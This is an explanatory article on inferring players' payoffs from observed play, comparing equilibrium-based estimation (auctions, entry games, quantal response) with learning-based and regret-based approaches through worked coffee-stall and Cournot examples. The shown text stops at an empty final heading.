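# Inferring payoffs from play: equilibrium assumptions versus models of learning

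## What is inferred from play, and what do the two approaches assume?

Inverse game theory uses how people play a game to work out what they want. A game here is any situation in which each person's outcome depends on the others' choices as well as their own, such as bidding, pricing or picking a route to work. Theorists usually start from the payoffs, a number for each player for each combination of choices, and deduce the play. In the inverse problem, an analyst infers the payoffs from the play, such as what a click is worth to an advertiser who bids for it or what it costs an airline to serve a route. In *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026) ask which payoffs could have generated the behaviour.

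Inferring players' payoffs from their actions requires an assumption about how they choose actions given those payoffs. *Equilibrium-based inference* assumes that play has already settled to where each player's strategy is a best response to the others'. *Learning-based inference* allows that players may still be learning, and either models how they adapt or assumes only that they have not done too badly overall.

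### A game with one unknown cost

Alice and Bob each sell coffee, and every morning each decides whether to open a stall on the same small square. A lone stall takes in 10. If both open, each takes in 4. Opening costs *c*, and staying home earns nothing. Alice's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Bob opens | Bob stays home |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice opens** | 4 − *c*, 4 − *c* | 10 − *c*, 0 |
| **Alice stays home** | 0, 10 − *c* | 0, 0 |

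The true cost *c* is 6, so a lone seller makes a profit of 4 and two sellers lose 2 each. The analyst can count customers and so knows the revenues, but does not know *c*. Unknown quantities like *c* are the *payoff parameters*. Because the same two people face the same game every day, it is a *repeated game*. The analyst's *action data* are the list of who opened on which days, and that list in date order is a *trajectory*. If play eventually settles, the part of the trajectory before then is the *transient*.

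A *best response* is the action with the highest payoff given what the others do. If Bob opens, Alice should stay home (0 beats −2), and if he stays home, she should open (4 beats 0). A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own strategy. The coffee game has two equilibria in pure strategies, where nobody randomises. In one, Alice opens and Bob stays home, and in the other, Bob opens and Alice stays home. The game also has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, where each seller privately randomises and opens with probability 2/3. If Bob does this, opening earns Alice 4 a third of the time and −2 otherwise. Her average payoff from opening is then 0, the same as from staying home, so she has no reason to change her odds.

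Nash equilibrium requires the players to randomise independently, but *correlated equilibrium* does not. Suppose a referee tosses a fair coin each morning and, depending on how it lands, privately tells Alice to open and Bob to stay home, or the other way round. If Alice hears "open", she knows Bob is at home, and she earns 4 by obeying. If she hears "stay home", she knows Bob is on the square, and she would lose 2 by disobeying. Each seller averages 2 a day under this arrangement, compared with 0 in the mixed equilibrium. A joint distribution of play is a correlated equilibrium when no player can expect to gain by disobeying an instruction drawn from it. *Learning (Coarse)-Correlated Equilibria in General-Sum Games* (Barakat, 2025) illustrates the idea with a traffic light, in a game of the same shape. Shared habits can also take the place of the referee. The coin toss is one of many such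 arrangements, and *The Set of Correlated Equilibria 2 x 2 Games* (Calvó-Armengol) shows that in games of this type the correlated equilibria fill a polytope with five corners.

A *coarse correlated equilibrium* is a joint distribution of play from which no player gains by committing beforehand to one fixed action. Alice now has to decide whether to obey before she hears the instruction. Obeying earns her 2 on average, always opening would earn 1, and always staying home 0, so the coin toss passes this test too. *Query Complexity of Correlated Equilibrium* (2013) notes that correlated and coarse correlated equilibria coincide whenever every player has just two actions, so no example from the coffee game could separate them.

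With three actions, a coarse correlated equilibrium need not be a correlated equilibrium. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) uses a version of rock-paper-scissors in which ties hurt both players badly. Suppose a referee chooses at random between scissors against paper and paper against scissors, and tells each player their move. A player averages 0 by obeying or by committing in advance to rock, and does much worse by committing to paper or scissors because of the ties. But a player told to play paper knows the opponent is about to play scissors, and would rather switch to rock. The arrangement is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium but not a correlated one.

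Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium. An analyst who assumes only that play is a coarse correlated equilibrium is therefore much less likely to be wrong, but can draw far fewer conclusions. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk (2012), in *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play*, show that some games have coarse correlated equilibria in which players use only strictly dominated actions, meaning actions that do worse than some alternative whatever the rival does. In two-player zero-sum games, however, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the players' separate action frequencies in any coarse correlated equilibrium form a Nash equilibrium, as MacQueen (2023) sets out in *A Proof that Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Implies Nash Equilibrium*.

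### Regret

Equilibrium is a property of strategies, which the analyst never sees. Regret is a property of a record of play. It is the average payoff a player lost by not having played the best single action throughout, judged in hindsight. For player *i* over *T* days,

$$R_i = \max_{k}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[u_i\big(k,\,a_{-i}(t)\big) - u_i\big(a(t)\big)\Big]$$

where $a(t)$ is what everyone did on day *t*, $a_{-i}(t)$ is what the others did, $u_i$ is the player's payoff, and *k* runs over the player's actions. The formula holds the rival's moves fixed, as though Bob would have done exactly the same whatever Alice did.

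*Swap regret* is the average payoff lost by not having replaced each action, wherever it was played, with a better one. The fixed action *k* gives way to a replacement rule *f*:

$$S_i = \max_{f}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[u_i\big(f(a_i(t)),\,a_{-i}(t)\big) - u_i\big(a(t)\big)\Big]$$

In the first of two possible 200-day records, the sellers take turns opening, Alice on odd days and Bob on even days. Each averages 2, while the best fixed action, always opening, would have averaged 1, so each seller's regret is −1. No replacement rule would have improved either seller's average, so swap regret is 0.

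In the second record, both open on odd days and both stay home on even days. Each averages −1. Always opening would again have averaged 1, so regret is 2. Staying home on odd days and opening on even days would have averaged 2, so swap regret is 3. Sensible people can get stuck like this. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk describe a two-by-two game in which each player best-responds to the other's average past behaviour. After an unlucky first move, the two miscoordinate forever, and regret never falls below about 0.59.

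The looser equilibrium concepts can be defined in terms of regret. Hartline shows that no player has positive regret exactly when the frequencies of joint play form a coarse correlated equilibrium, and that no player has swap regret exactly when those frequencies form a correlated equilibrium. The proof mostly consists of writing out the inequalities and seeing that they match. It does not show that learners reach low regret, which depends on how they learn.

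### The two recipes

*Econometrics for Learning Agents* (Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) describes the equilibrium approach as standard in economics. The analyst tabulates how often each player takes each action, assumes that each player is best-responding to the others' frequencies, and works out which payoffs would make that true. In the setting Barbara and colleagues study, each observation is an independent draw from one fixed pair of equilibrium strategies, so the order of the observations doesn't matter. In the coffee game, if both sellers open on two-thirds of days and the analyst takes this for the mixed equilibrium, the cost must be 6, the only value that leaves them indifferent.

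Learning-based inference comes in two versions. One uses the order of moves, through a *learning rule*: a formula that turns past play and payoffs into the next choice or its probabilities. Fictitious play, the rule that traps the players in Viossat and Zapechelnyuk's example, is among the oldest. Under another, regret matching, a player picks each action with probability proportional to the regret for not having played it. An and Du (2026), in *DIML*, build their method on a rule that is easy to follow in the coffee game:

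1. Guess a value of *c*.
2. For each day, compute what Alice would have earned from opening and from staying home, given what Bob actually did.
3. Move her running score for each action part of the way towards that number.
4. Convert the scores into probabilities for her next choice, with higher scores getting higher probabilities.
5. Do the same for Bob, and check how probable the guess makes the choices that the two really made.

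The analyst keeps the guess that makes the whole trajectory most probable. An and Du argue that equilibrium methods discard the most informative part of the data, the transient, in which players respond to payoffs they are still discovering. A seller who reacts to yesterday's crowd will misjudge less often when more money is at stake, so the rates of mistakes after busy and quiet days also help the analyst estimate the cost.

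In the other version, Nekipelov and colleagues assume only that each player's regret over the whole record is small, without specifying a learning rule. They collect every combination of payoff parameter and regret level that fits the record. This assumption is weaker than equilibrium but consistent with it, because if play is stable throughout, having no regret is what Nash equilibrium requires.

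The taking-turns record shows how far apart the answers can be. Each seller opens on half the days. An analyst who reads that as a mixed equilibrium gets a cost of 7, which is wrong. One who assumes no regret gets a range, from 4 to 10, which is vague but contains the truth. The in-step record has the same individual frequencies, so the equilibrium reading gives 7 again. The no-regret assumption now has no solution: whatever the cost, each seller has regret of at least 1.5 a day, so the analyst at least finds out that something is off. (In fairness to the equilibrium analyst, a simple check of whether the two sellers' choices are independent would expose both records.)

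### Three goals

"Explaining" play can mean at least three things, and success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others. The analyst may want to infer the payoffs, here *c*, or the learning rule, for example to find out whether people respond to average past play or only to yesterday's. The analyst may also want to make a *counterfactual prediction*, which is a forecast of play under rules or conditions that nobody has yet observed. An and Du score their method separately on fitting behaviour, recovering payoffs and predicting counterfactual play, because a model can fit observed behaviour closely even when its payoffs are wrong.

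Suppose the city plans to charge each seller 2 a day to open. "They alternate" describes the taking-turns record perfectly but doesn't help predict the fee's effect. Knowing that the true cost is 6 helps, because the fee would raise it to 8. In the mixed equilibrium, this would cut each seller's opening rate from two-thirds of days to one-third. But sellers who take turns would still make money at a cost of 8 and could carry on as before. To choose between these forecasts, the analyst needs assumptions about behaviour as well as payoffs.

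### Identification and misspecification

*Identification* is about whether unlimited data would determine a parameter's exact value, limit it to a set of values, or reveal nothing about it. The coffee game has an example of each. The mixed equilibrium determines *c* exactly, while low regret in the taking-turns record limits it to a range. If Alice's landlord secretly paid her 3 on every day that Bob opened, whatever she did, observing their play could not reveal the payment, because it never affects her choice.

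The landlord's payment is an instance of a general limit. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* that behaviour depends only on the differences between a player's payoffs from different actions, so an amount added equally to all of them cannot be inferred from play. Ostrovski and van Strien (2013) show in *Payoff Performance of Fictitious Play* that the scale of payoffs can be impossible to infer too, because multiplying one player's payoffs by any positive number leaves best responses, Nash equilibria and the paths of fictitious play unchanged. Watching people learn solves neither problem, though in the coffee game the known revenues fix the scale. These limits often don't matter for predicting play, but they do matter for judging welfare. Ostrovski and van Strien prove that for any game in which both players have the same number of actions and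 the only equilibrium mixes all of them, there is another game with the same behaviour in which both players earn more from fictitious play than they would at that equilibrium.

Without restrictions on payoffs, the equilibrium assumption reveals very little about them. Barbara and colleagues point out that a game in which every payoff is zero is consistent with any play, so they try to estimate the whole set of payoffs that fit. But that set can change greatly with a difference in play that no realistic sample could detect. Suppose Bob opens every day and Alice never does. In an exact equilibrium, her cost must be at least 4. If she instead opens with a tiny probability, such as one day in a million, she must be indifferent between opening and not opening, so her cost must be exactly 4.

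A parameter can also be identified in principle but estimated too imprecisely to be useful. If the analyst did not know the revenues, a single opening rate for Bob would reveal only Alice's average profit from opening, not how much his presence hurts her. To separate the two, the analyst needs Bob's rate to vary while Alice's payoffs stay fixed. Liu and Lin (2026), in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, observe that rates of 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 count as variation mathematically but differ too little to be much use. In their data on US airline routes, Southwest was active so consistently (95.4% of the time) that even the best-measured effect of a rival's presence had an interval nearly six times as wide as the whole range of observed behaviour.

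*Misspecification*, a different failure, means fitting a model whose assumptions about behaviour are false. More data does not help, and can hurt, because the margin of error shrinks around the wrong number. The analyst who mistakes alternating sellers for randomising ones will be more confident that the cost is 7 after ten years of data than after one. Nekipelov and colleagues give reasons to expect misspecification in real markets. Equilibrium strategies can be hard to compute, reaching them can take more information than the players have, and there may be several equilibria, so the analyst has to guess which one is being played.

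Learning models can be misspecified just as badly. For example, an analyst might fit the taking-turns record with a rule under which each seller reacts only to what the rival did yesterday. At the true cost, this rule predicts the opposite of what happens every day. It predicts that Alice will stay home the day after Bob opens, but that is when she opens. The rule fits best when her sensitivity to payoffs is set to zero, so the analyst would conclude that two people who coordinate perfectly are deciding by coin toss.

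## How does equilibrium-based inference recover payoffs?

A player's choice depends on what they want and on what they expect the others to do, and the analyst observes neither. In equilibrium, players' expectations are correct, so the analyst can infer them from the record of play. Only the payoffs then remain unknown. Economists have developed this idea furthest for auctions, where the algebra is short.

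### Inverting a bid

In a first-price sealed-bid auction, bidders submit secret bids, and the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. Each bidder knows their *value*, the amount the object is worth to them. Bidding the full value leaves no profit, so bidders bid less. The analyst sees the bids and wants to infer the values from them.

In early methods, the analyst guessed a distribution of bidders' values, solved for the equilibrium bids and compared them with the data. Aryal, Gabrielli and Vuong (2014), in *Semiparametric Estimation of First-Price Auction Models*, recount that this required so much computation that researchers considered only very simple distributions. Guerre, Perrigne and Vuong (2000), in *Optimal Nonparametric Estimation of First-price Auctions*, showed that the distribution of values can instead be recovered from the bids and the number of bidders, without assuming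 its shape.

Bajari and Hortacsu (2003), in *Are Structural Estimates of Auction Models Reasonable?*, set out the derivation. Suppose *N* bidders draw their values independently from the same distribution and care only about expected profit. Let $G(b)$ be the share of bids below *b*, and $g(b)$ the density of bids at *b*, meaning how tightly they cluster there. A bid of *b* wins if all *N* − 1 rivals bid less, so a bidder with value *v* expects a profit of

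$$(v-b)\,G(b)^{N-1}$$

Raising the bid slightly means paying more in every auction the bidder would have won anyway, but it also wins a few extra auctions, each worth *v* − *b*. At the best bid, the gain and the cost are equal:

$$(v-b)\,(N-1)\,G(b)^{N-2}\,g(b) = G(b)^{N-1}$$

Solving for *v* gives

$$v = b + \frac{G(b)}{(N-1)\,g(b)}$$

The analyst can estimate everything on the right from the bids.

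For example, suppose there are three bidders and the bids are spread evenly between 0 and 20. For a bid of 16, $G$ is 0.8 and $g$ is 0.05, so the value is 16 + 0.8/(2 × 0.05) = 24. Repeating this for every bid gives values spread evenly between 0 and 30. Each bidder bids two-thirds of their value.

With real data, the analyst first estimates $G$ and $g$ and computes a value for each bid, then estimates the distribution of those values. Guerre and colleagues prove that their version of this procedure converges as fast as any method can without assuming a shape for the distribution. Convergence is still slow, as Aryal and colleagues point out, especially when the analyst has to control for many differences between the auctions. The estimates are also unreliable near the highest and lowest bids. Because the formula divides by an estimated density, the computed values are sensitive to errors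 in that estimate at every bid. For example, if the analyst put $g$ at 0.04 instead of 0.05, the bid of 16 would imply a value of 26.

The formula combines an assumption that bidders maximise something with an assumption about what they believe. Changing either changes the answer, even though the bid of 16 and the spread of actual bids stay the same:

| What the analyst assumes about the bidder | Value implied by a bid of 16 |
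|---|---|
| Faces two rivals, knows how they bid, maximises expected profit | 24 |
| The same, but faces five rivals | 19.2 |
| Faces two rivals, but is risk-averse (cares about the square root of profit) | 20 |
| Faces two rivals and wrongly believes that they bid evenly between 10 and 20 | 19 |

Equilibrium requires bidders' beliefs to match actual bidding, which rules out the last row. *An Equilibrium Model of the First-Price Auction with Strategic Uncertainty* (2022) makes the weaker assumption that bidders rely on a few summary statistics and choose a bid that limits their worst case. The bids again imply a unique distribution of values, but through a different formula.

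### Using frequencies as beliefs

Athey and Haile (2006), in *Empirical Models of Auctions*, explain that this works because each player in an equilibrium is best responding to a distribution of play that the analyst can observe. The same reasoning applies to *entry games*, in which firms decide whether to operate in a market. In *two-step estimation*, the analyst first measures how often each firm enters under given conditions, then treats those frequencies as the rivals' beliefs and studies each firm's decision separately, as a choice against known odds.

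The coffee game is a small entry game. Suppose that every morning something private, such as an errand or a bad night's sleep, makes opening a little more or less attractive to each seller. Under the usual assumption about how these shocks vary, Alice's probability of opening, $p_A$, satisfies

$$\ln\frac{p_A}{1-p_A} = \frac{10-6p_B-c}{\lambda}$$

where $p_B$ is Bob's probability of opening and *λ* measures the size of the shocks. The numerator is Alice's average profit from opening, since she takes in 10 when she is alone and 6 less when Bob is there.

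Suppose that in some months Bob's nephew helps him for free, which lowers Bob's cost but doesn't affect Alice's payoffs. In those months Bob opens on 80% of days and Alice on 40%. In the other months Bob opens on 40% of days and Alice on 69%. The left side of the equation is about −0.4 when the nephew helps and 0.8 when he doesn't, so (5.2 − *c*)/*λ* = −0.4 and (7.6 − *c*)/*λ* = 0.8, which gives *λ* = 2 and *c* = 6. The method's main attraction is that the analyst never has to compute an equilibrium. Bajari and Hortacsu use the same shortcut for auctions with bidders whose choices are noisy. They assume bidders believe each bid wins as often as it does in the data.

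In *dynamic games*, current choices affect later situations, so a firm also has to consider the future. The analyst first estimates how often firms take each action in each situation and how one situation leads to another. From these estimates, the analyst works out what future a firm could expect after each action and looks for payoffs that make the observed actions the best ones. Athey and Haile describe a study by Jofre-Bonet and Pesendorfer (2003) of auctions for highway construction contracts, in which a firm that wins today has less capacity for later jobs. The study found a fairly large gap between bids and costs and attributed half of it to the value of keeping capacity free. An analyst who treated each auction as a one-off would have attributed the whole gap to weak competition.

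The method depends on the measured frequencies matching the players' beliefs. If towns play different equilibria, frequencies pooled across them won't match the beliefs of players in any town. Bidders in an auction may also respond to something the analyst can't see, such as damage to the object for sale, and then the pooled distribution of bids differs from the one they expected.

A record of equilibrium play also lacks frequencies for situations that equilibrium play avoids. In *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data*, Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues (2025) construct an example of this in a game with only three situations. One player can steer play into a situation that never comes up in equilibrium, so no amount of data from equilibrium play shows how the other player should act there. Their result is about imitating players, not inferring payoffs, but two-step estimation of a dynamic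 game needs the same missing frequencies.

### Noisy players

The shocks in the coffee game could equally be mistakes. In a *quantal response equilibrium*, players choose better actions more often than worse ones, and each responds to the others' actual, noisy behaviour. With the usual choice of noise, every player's choices follow an equation like Alice's. As *λ* approaches zero, play approaches a Nash equilibrium, and as *λ* grows, players choose more randomly. Computer scientists get the same equations by adding a bonus for randomness (entropy) to each player's payoff, and call the result an *entropy-regularised game*.

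Payoffs are easier to infer from play when players' choices are noisy. Under exact Nash equilibrium, an action that a player never takes gives the analyst only an inequality. With noise, players take every action some of the time, and each action's frequency gives an equation. If payoffs are a weighted sum of known features, these equations are linear in the weights.

Noise also sometimes leaves only one equilibrium. Yu, Salfity and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse Matrix Games with Unique Quantal Response Equilibrium*, give a sufficient condition for uniqueness, which zero-sum games satisfy and the coffee game does not. If both sellers have a cost of 6, the coffee game has a single noisy equilibrium anyway at *λ* = 2, but it has three at *λ* = 1. In one, both sellers open on about 60% of days. In the other two, one seller opens on about 96% of days and the other on about 15%.

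The analyst rarely knows how noisy the players are. Without the nephew, the analyst would have only one equation for two unknowns, the cost and *λ*. The months in which Bob opens on 80% of days and Alice on 40% fit any cost equal to 5.2 + 0.4*λ*, so the cost is 5.2 if Alice makes no mistakes, 6 if *λ* is 2 and 7.2 if *λ* is 5. Bajari and Hortacsu face the same problem in auctions. If the number of bidders never changes, bids from noisy bidders can always be explained equally well by bidders who make no mistakes but have different values. They can separate the two explanations only because their data include auctions with three bidders and auctions with six, with values drawn from the same distribution.

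A further ambiguity arises if the analyst doesn't know the revenues either. Doubling both *λ* and every payoff leaves the equations unchanged, so the analyst can't distinguish a careful player with little at stake from a careless one with a lot at stake. In *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025) estimate payoffs and noise together in two-player zero-sum games. They first estimate the ratio of payoffs to noise, then separate the two by assuming a known overall size for the payoff parameters. They prove that this gives a unique answer exactly when the observed frequencies provide enough independent equations and the players are not choosing uniformly at random. The error then falls with the square root of the number of observations, so halving it takes four times the data.

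The analyst sets the overall size of the payoffs by convention rather than inferring it from play. To test how much this choice matters, Virk and colleagues simulated games with 20 actions per player and eight payoff parameters, and gave their method an overall size that was wrong by up to a factor of ten in either direction. The method recovered the relative weights of the parameters about as accurately as it did with the correct size. An analyst can therefore learn that a player cares twice as much about one thing as another, but not how much either matters in absolute terms.

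### Inverting games in general

Many games lack the convenient formulas that auctions and entry games have. Methods from *inverse game theory* search for payoffs that would make observed play an equilibrium, whatever the game. *Multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning* infers payoffs for agents who move through a series of situations, such as drivers in traffic, usually also by assuming that they are at an equilibrium.

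In *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning*, Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues (2025) search for payoffs using an algorithm with two opposing parts. One part proposes payoff parameters, and the other looks for the most profitable ways for players to deviate from what they did. The search ends with parameters under which no player could have gained by deviating, if such parameters exist. In the coffee game, if both sellers open independently on two-thirds of days, the second part would find a profitable deviation at any cost other than 6. Goktas and colleagues prove that the search is fast for a large class of games, including many dynamic ones. They also used the approach to forecast prices in Spanish electricity markets, where it beat ARIMA, a standard statistical method that extrapolates from a series' own past. This result supports the forecasts more than the inferred payoffs, which nobody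 could check.

### What stays hidden

Even if play is exactly at equilibrium, many games may share that equilibrium. Goktas and colleagues note that any game with constant payoffs, such as the all-zero game, fits any play. Players in such a game have no reason to prefer one action to another, so whatever they do is a best response. Assuming noisy players removes this trivial answer, because noisy players in a constant-payoff game would choose uniformly at random. But Yu and colleagues observe that different costs can still produce the same noisy equilibrium.

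In auctions, researchers can't tell from bids alone whether bidders care about each other's information. A bidder for an oil field would like to see rivals' geological surveys because they help indicate how much oil there is. A bidder for a painting to hang at home may not care what anyone else thinks of it. Athey and Haile show that any bids from the first kind of auction also fit a model of the second kind. The difference matters for predicting what would happen under other auction rules. Other kinds of data can help. For US offshore oil leases, researchers could also use data on how much the oil turned out to be worth.

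Barbara and colleagues estimate the *feasible payoff set*, which contains every payoff that fits, instead of choosing one. An analyst can narrow the set later, for example after learning that the game is symmetric. Their analysis covers two-player games with *n* actions per player and payoffs between −1 and 1. They require every payoff in the estimated set to be within *ε* of one in the true set, and vice versa, so the estimate can neither leave out a large region nor include a spurious one.

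No method can guarantee this for all exact equilibria, because of very rare actions such as Alice's one-in-a-million openings. The problem becomes solvable if the players use every action in their strategies with at least some minimum probability *π*. For a permitted failure rate of *δ*, the number of observations required is then, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

$$\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\log\big(1/(1-\pi)\big)} + \frac{n+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

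The left-hand term covers the observations needed to see every action that the players use. For instance, it takes about 300 observations to have a 95% chance of seeing an action that is played with probability 1%. The right-hand term covers the observations needed to measure the frequencies accurately.

Another way out is to assume only an *approximate* equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a small amount *α* by switching. For small *ε*, the number of observations required is then of order

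$$\frac{n+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2\alpha}$$

A stricter tolerance makes the set harder to estimate. Suppose Alice opens on one day in 100 and the tolerance is 0.01 a day. Opening could then be up to 1 worse for her than staying home. If she opens on one day in 200, it could be up to 2 worse. The analyst must distinguish between these two small frequencies to know how wide the set is, and with a smaller tolerance, even smaller frequencies matter.

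For both kinds of equilibrium, Barbara and colleagues prove that a very simple method does nearly as well as any method can. It counts how often the players took each action and returns all payoffs that would make those frequencies an equilibrium. The guarantees require the players' strategies to stay fixed, and the paper leaves the case where players are still learning for future work.

### Rewards that still work when the opponent changes

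A payoff estimate that fits the record may be useless for deciding what to do next. Suppose a ranger patrols a valley on half of all days, chosen at random, and wants to know what a poacher stands to gain there. The poacher might gain 10 on days without a patrol and lose 4 on days with one, or might gain 4 without a patrol and 2 with one. Both pairs average 3, so the poacher behaves the same way. If the ranger starts patrolling on 90% of days, the first pair averages −2.6, which would keep the poacher away, but the second still averages 2.2. The ranger could never learn which pair is true by watching the poacher for longer under the old schedule.

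Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) prove a general version of this in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*. They study a leader who commits to a strategy and a follower who responds to it with some noise, and they judge an estimate of the follower's rewards by how much the leader loses by relying on it, not by how close it is to the truth. In some games, no method that observes only one fixed pair of strategies can guarantee a small loss, even with unlimited data and whichever strategy the leader commits to.

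Their solution is for the leader to experiment, using an algorithm that chooses strategies to which the follower's responses will be informative. The leader's loss then shrinks with the square root of the number of interactions, and they prove that no algorithm can improve on that rate by more than logarithmic factors. In a simulation of wildlife protection, actively choosing the patrols improved both the reward estimates and the patrols based on them. An outside analyst with only old records can't experiment, and has to hope that circumstances varied the leader's strategy, as the nephew varied Bob's. Bergerault and colleagues also assume that the follower already responds well to each new strategy, so a poacher who took months to notice the new patrols would mislead the ranger.

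### The case for assuming equilibrium

The inversion requires only that bidders know roughly how often a given bid wins and choose well given those odds. Someone who has bid in hundreds of similar auctions could know the odds from experience. Bidders don't have to solve the complicated differential equation that determines equilibrium bids in a first-price auction. Bajari and Hortacsu concede that even committed believers in rationality might balk at assuming that they do.

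The alternative also requires a record of what bidders saw and a theory of how they learned from it, while an analyst who assumes equilibrium needs neither. Bajari and Hortacsu try a version of the auction formula in which bidders estimate their chances from the bids they have seen so far. The algebra is the same, but the analyst has to reconstruct what each bidder knew before every bid. This was possible because the organisers of the experiment they used wrote all the bids on a blackboard after each auction. In many procurement auctions, only the winning bid or a rough summary becomes public.

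The analyst can also use equilibrium to predict play under new rules. In the numerical example, values are spread evenly between 0 and 30. If three more bidders joined, each would bid five-sixths of their value instead of two-thirds, so the bidder with a value of 24 would bid 20 rather than 16, and the seller's average revenue would rise from 15 to about 21.4. Extrapolating from the old bids would miss this change in bidding. Athey and Haile list real questions that such predictions can address, such as whether governments set minimum prices too low or how a merger would affect procurement costs. They report preliminary estimates by Hortaçsu that Turkey's treasury would not have raised more money by switching to an auction in which all winners pay the same price. Such predictions assume that players reach the new equilibrium, and in games with several equilibria the analyst must also guess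 which one they will reach.

The approach is most credible where the same experienced players have faced the same rules for a long time, as in the offshore oil auctions. The winner of an oil lease tends to be whoever was most optimistic about the oil, so bidders have to allow for the fact that winning suggests they overestimated it. This inference is subtle, but Athey and Haile report that the companies' bids took it into account. The approach is less credible for newcomers, who may misjudge how their rivals bid. The bidder in the last row of the table has a value of 19 but wrongly believes that rivals never bid below 10, so an analyst who assumes equilibrium would record the value as 24.

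## How does it go wrong when players are still adapting?

While players are still adjusting, what they do differs from what would be best for them. An analyst who assumes equilibrium wrongly attributes that difference to their payoffs.

An example with two identical firms shows how large the error can be. The firms compete by choosing how much to produce, which economists call *Cournot competition*. The price is 100 minus their total output, and each unit costs 10 to make. If one firm makes $q$, the other's best response is $(90-q)/2$. In equilibrium, each makes 30 and the price is 40.

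Suppose both firms start cautiously, at an output of 15 each, and every period each moves halfway to its best response. The best response to 15 is 37.5, so both go to 26.25. The best response to 26.25 is about 31.9, so both go to 29.06.

The analyst knows how the price depends on output and sees what the firms make, but doesn't know their cost. With a unit cost of $c$, each firm's equilibrium output is $(100-c)/3$, so the analyst infers a cost of 100 minus three times the output:

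| Period | Output per firm | Price | Inferred cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 70 | 55 |
| 1 | 26.25 | 47.50 | 21.25 |
| 2 | 29.06 | 41.88 | 12.81 |
| 3 | 29.77 | 40.47 | 10.70 |

The true cost is 10 throughout. An analyst who assumes equilibrium in every period would think costs fell by more than three-quarters in two periods, and might attribute the fall to better technology. The analyst couldn't detect this mistake from the outputs, because firms that were always in equilibrium and whose costs really fell that way would have produced the same amounts.

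### How fast the bias fades

Let *s* be the share of the gap that firms close each period, and $q^*$ the equilibrium output, $(100-c)/3$. Then

$$q_{t+1} = q_t + s\left(\frac{100-c-q_t}{2}-q_t\right)$$

Subtracting $q^*$ from both sides gives

$$q_{t+1}-q^* = \left(1-\tfrac{3}{2}s\right)(q_t-q^*)$$

The inferred cost is off by three times the shortfall in output, so

$$\hat c_t - c = 3\,(q^*-q_0)\left(1-\tfrac{3}{2}s\right)^t$$

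In the example, the bias starts at 45 and falls by a factor of four every period, so it drops below 1 after three periods. If the firms moved only a tenth of the way each time, that would take 24 periods. If they moved all the way, they would overshoot, and the inferred cost would go from 55 to −12.5 to 21.25. The direction of the bias depends on where the firms start. If they rush into a market and produce too much, their inferred costs are lower than their true costs.

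Averaging over periods makes the bias last longer. Over the first *T* periods, the average bias is roughly $2(q^*-q_0)/(sT)$, or 60/*T* in the example. After ten periods, the cost estimated from the latest output alone would be almost exactly right, but the estimate from the average would still be 16.

In *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria*, Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan (2026) simulated 20 firms selling in seven markets and added random noise to their equilibrium outputs. With almost no noise, the inferred payoffs predicted equilibrium outputs under new conditions nearly perfectly. Once the noise passed about 5%, a standard method's predictions became much worse, and with heavy noise they got worse still as the data grew. Feik and colleagues propose choosing the payoffs under which players could have gained least by switching, and this method's predictions stayed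 far more accurate. But it wouldn't correct the estimate in the two-firm market. For the first three periods, it gives a cost of 29.7, the average of the three equilibrium estimates. Averaging doesn't remove the error because the firms' deviations, unlike random noise, are all in the same direction and don't cancel out.

### Using the movement as evidence

An analyst who models the adjustment can recover the true cost from the same three outputs. Each step the firms take is proportional to the gap between the equilibrium estimate and the true cost:

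$$q_{t+1}-q_t = \frac{s}{2}\,\big(\hat c_t-c\big)$$

The first step is 11.25, so $11.25 = \frac{s}{2}(55-c)$. The second is 2.8125, so $2.8125=\frac{s}{2}(21.25-c)$. Dividing the first equation by the second gives $4(21.25-c)=55-c$, so *c* = 10 and *s* = ½. This is a small example of An and Du's argument that play away from equilibrium can narrow down the payoffs. Once both firms are at 30, they stop moving, so any speed fits.

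Two transitions are just enough to estimate two unknowns, so they can't test the model. A third can, because the rule predicts that the next output will be 29.77. The estimate is also sensitive to measurement error. Recording the third output as 29.5 instead of 29.06 would give an estimated cost of about 7.5, while the equilibrium formula would give 11.5, which is closer to the truth.

Getting the speed wrong does more damage. Rearranging the equation for a step gives

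$$c = \hat c_t - \frac{2\,(q_{t+1}-q_t)}{s}$$

which is the equilibrium estimate with a correction for how much the firms are still moving. An analyst who assumes full adjustment sets *s* to 1 and infers a cost of 32.5 from the first transition and 15.6 from the second. Both are worse than the equilibrium estimates from the later output in each pair, 21.25 and 12.81. In this market, that is true whenever firms really move less than four-fifths of the way. An analyst who assumes that they move only a quarter of the way overcorrects and infers −35 from the first transition.

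The disagreement between the cost estimates of 32.5 and 15.6 at least shows that either the cost changed or the learning rule is wrong. An analyst who fits one cost to all the transitions together would miss this disagreement unless they also checked each transition separately.

An analyst who knows the correct speed still can't tell why the firms move as they do. The firms might be slow to change production. They might instead best-respond fully to a forecast of their rival's output, which starts at 60 and moves half-way towards the rival's actual output each time. The forecasts would then be 60, 37.5 and 31.9, and the outputs would be the same as before. Or the firms might give equal weight to best-responding and to copying their rival. The cost is 10 in all three cases, so in this market the analyst can get the payoffs right without knowing which explanation is true.

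People in laboratories seem to mix motives like these. In *Stability of the Cournot Process*, Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2002) ran 40-period markets with four firms and gave participants a calculator that could work out their best response. Participants moved all the way to it in only about 5% of cases. When they could adjust in every period, they moved on average about 43% of the way towards the best response and 32% of the way towards their rivals' average output.

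### From costs to forecasts

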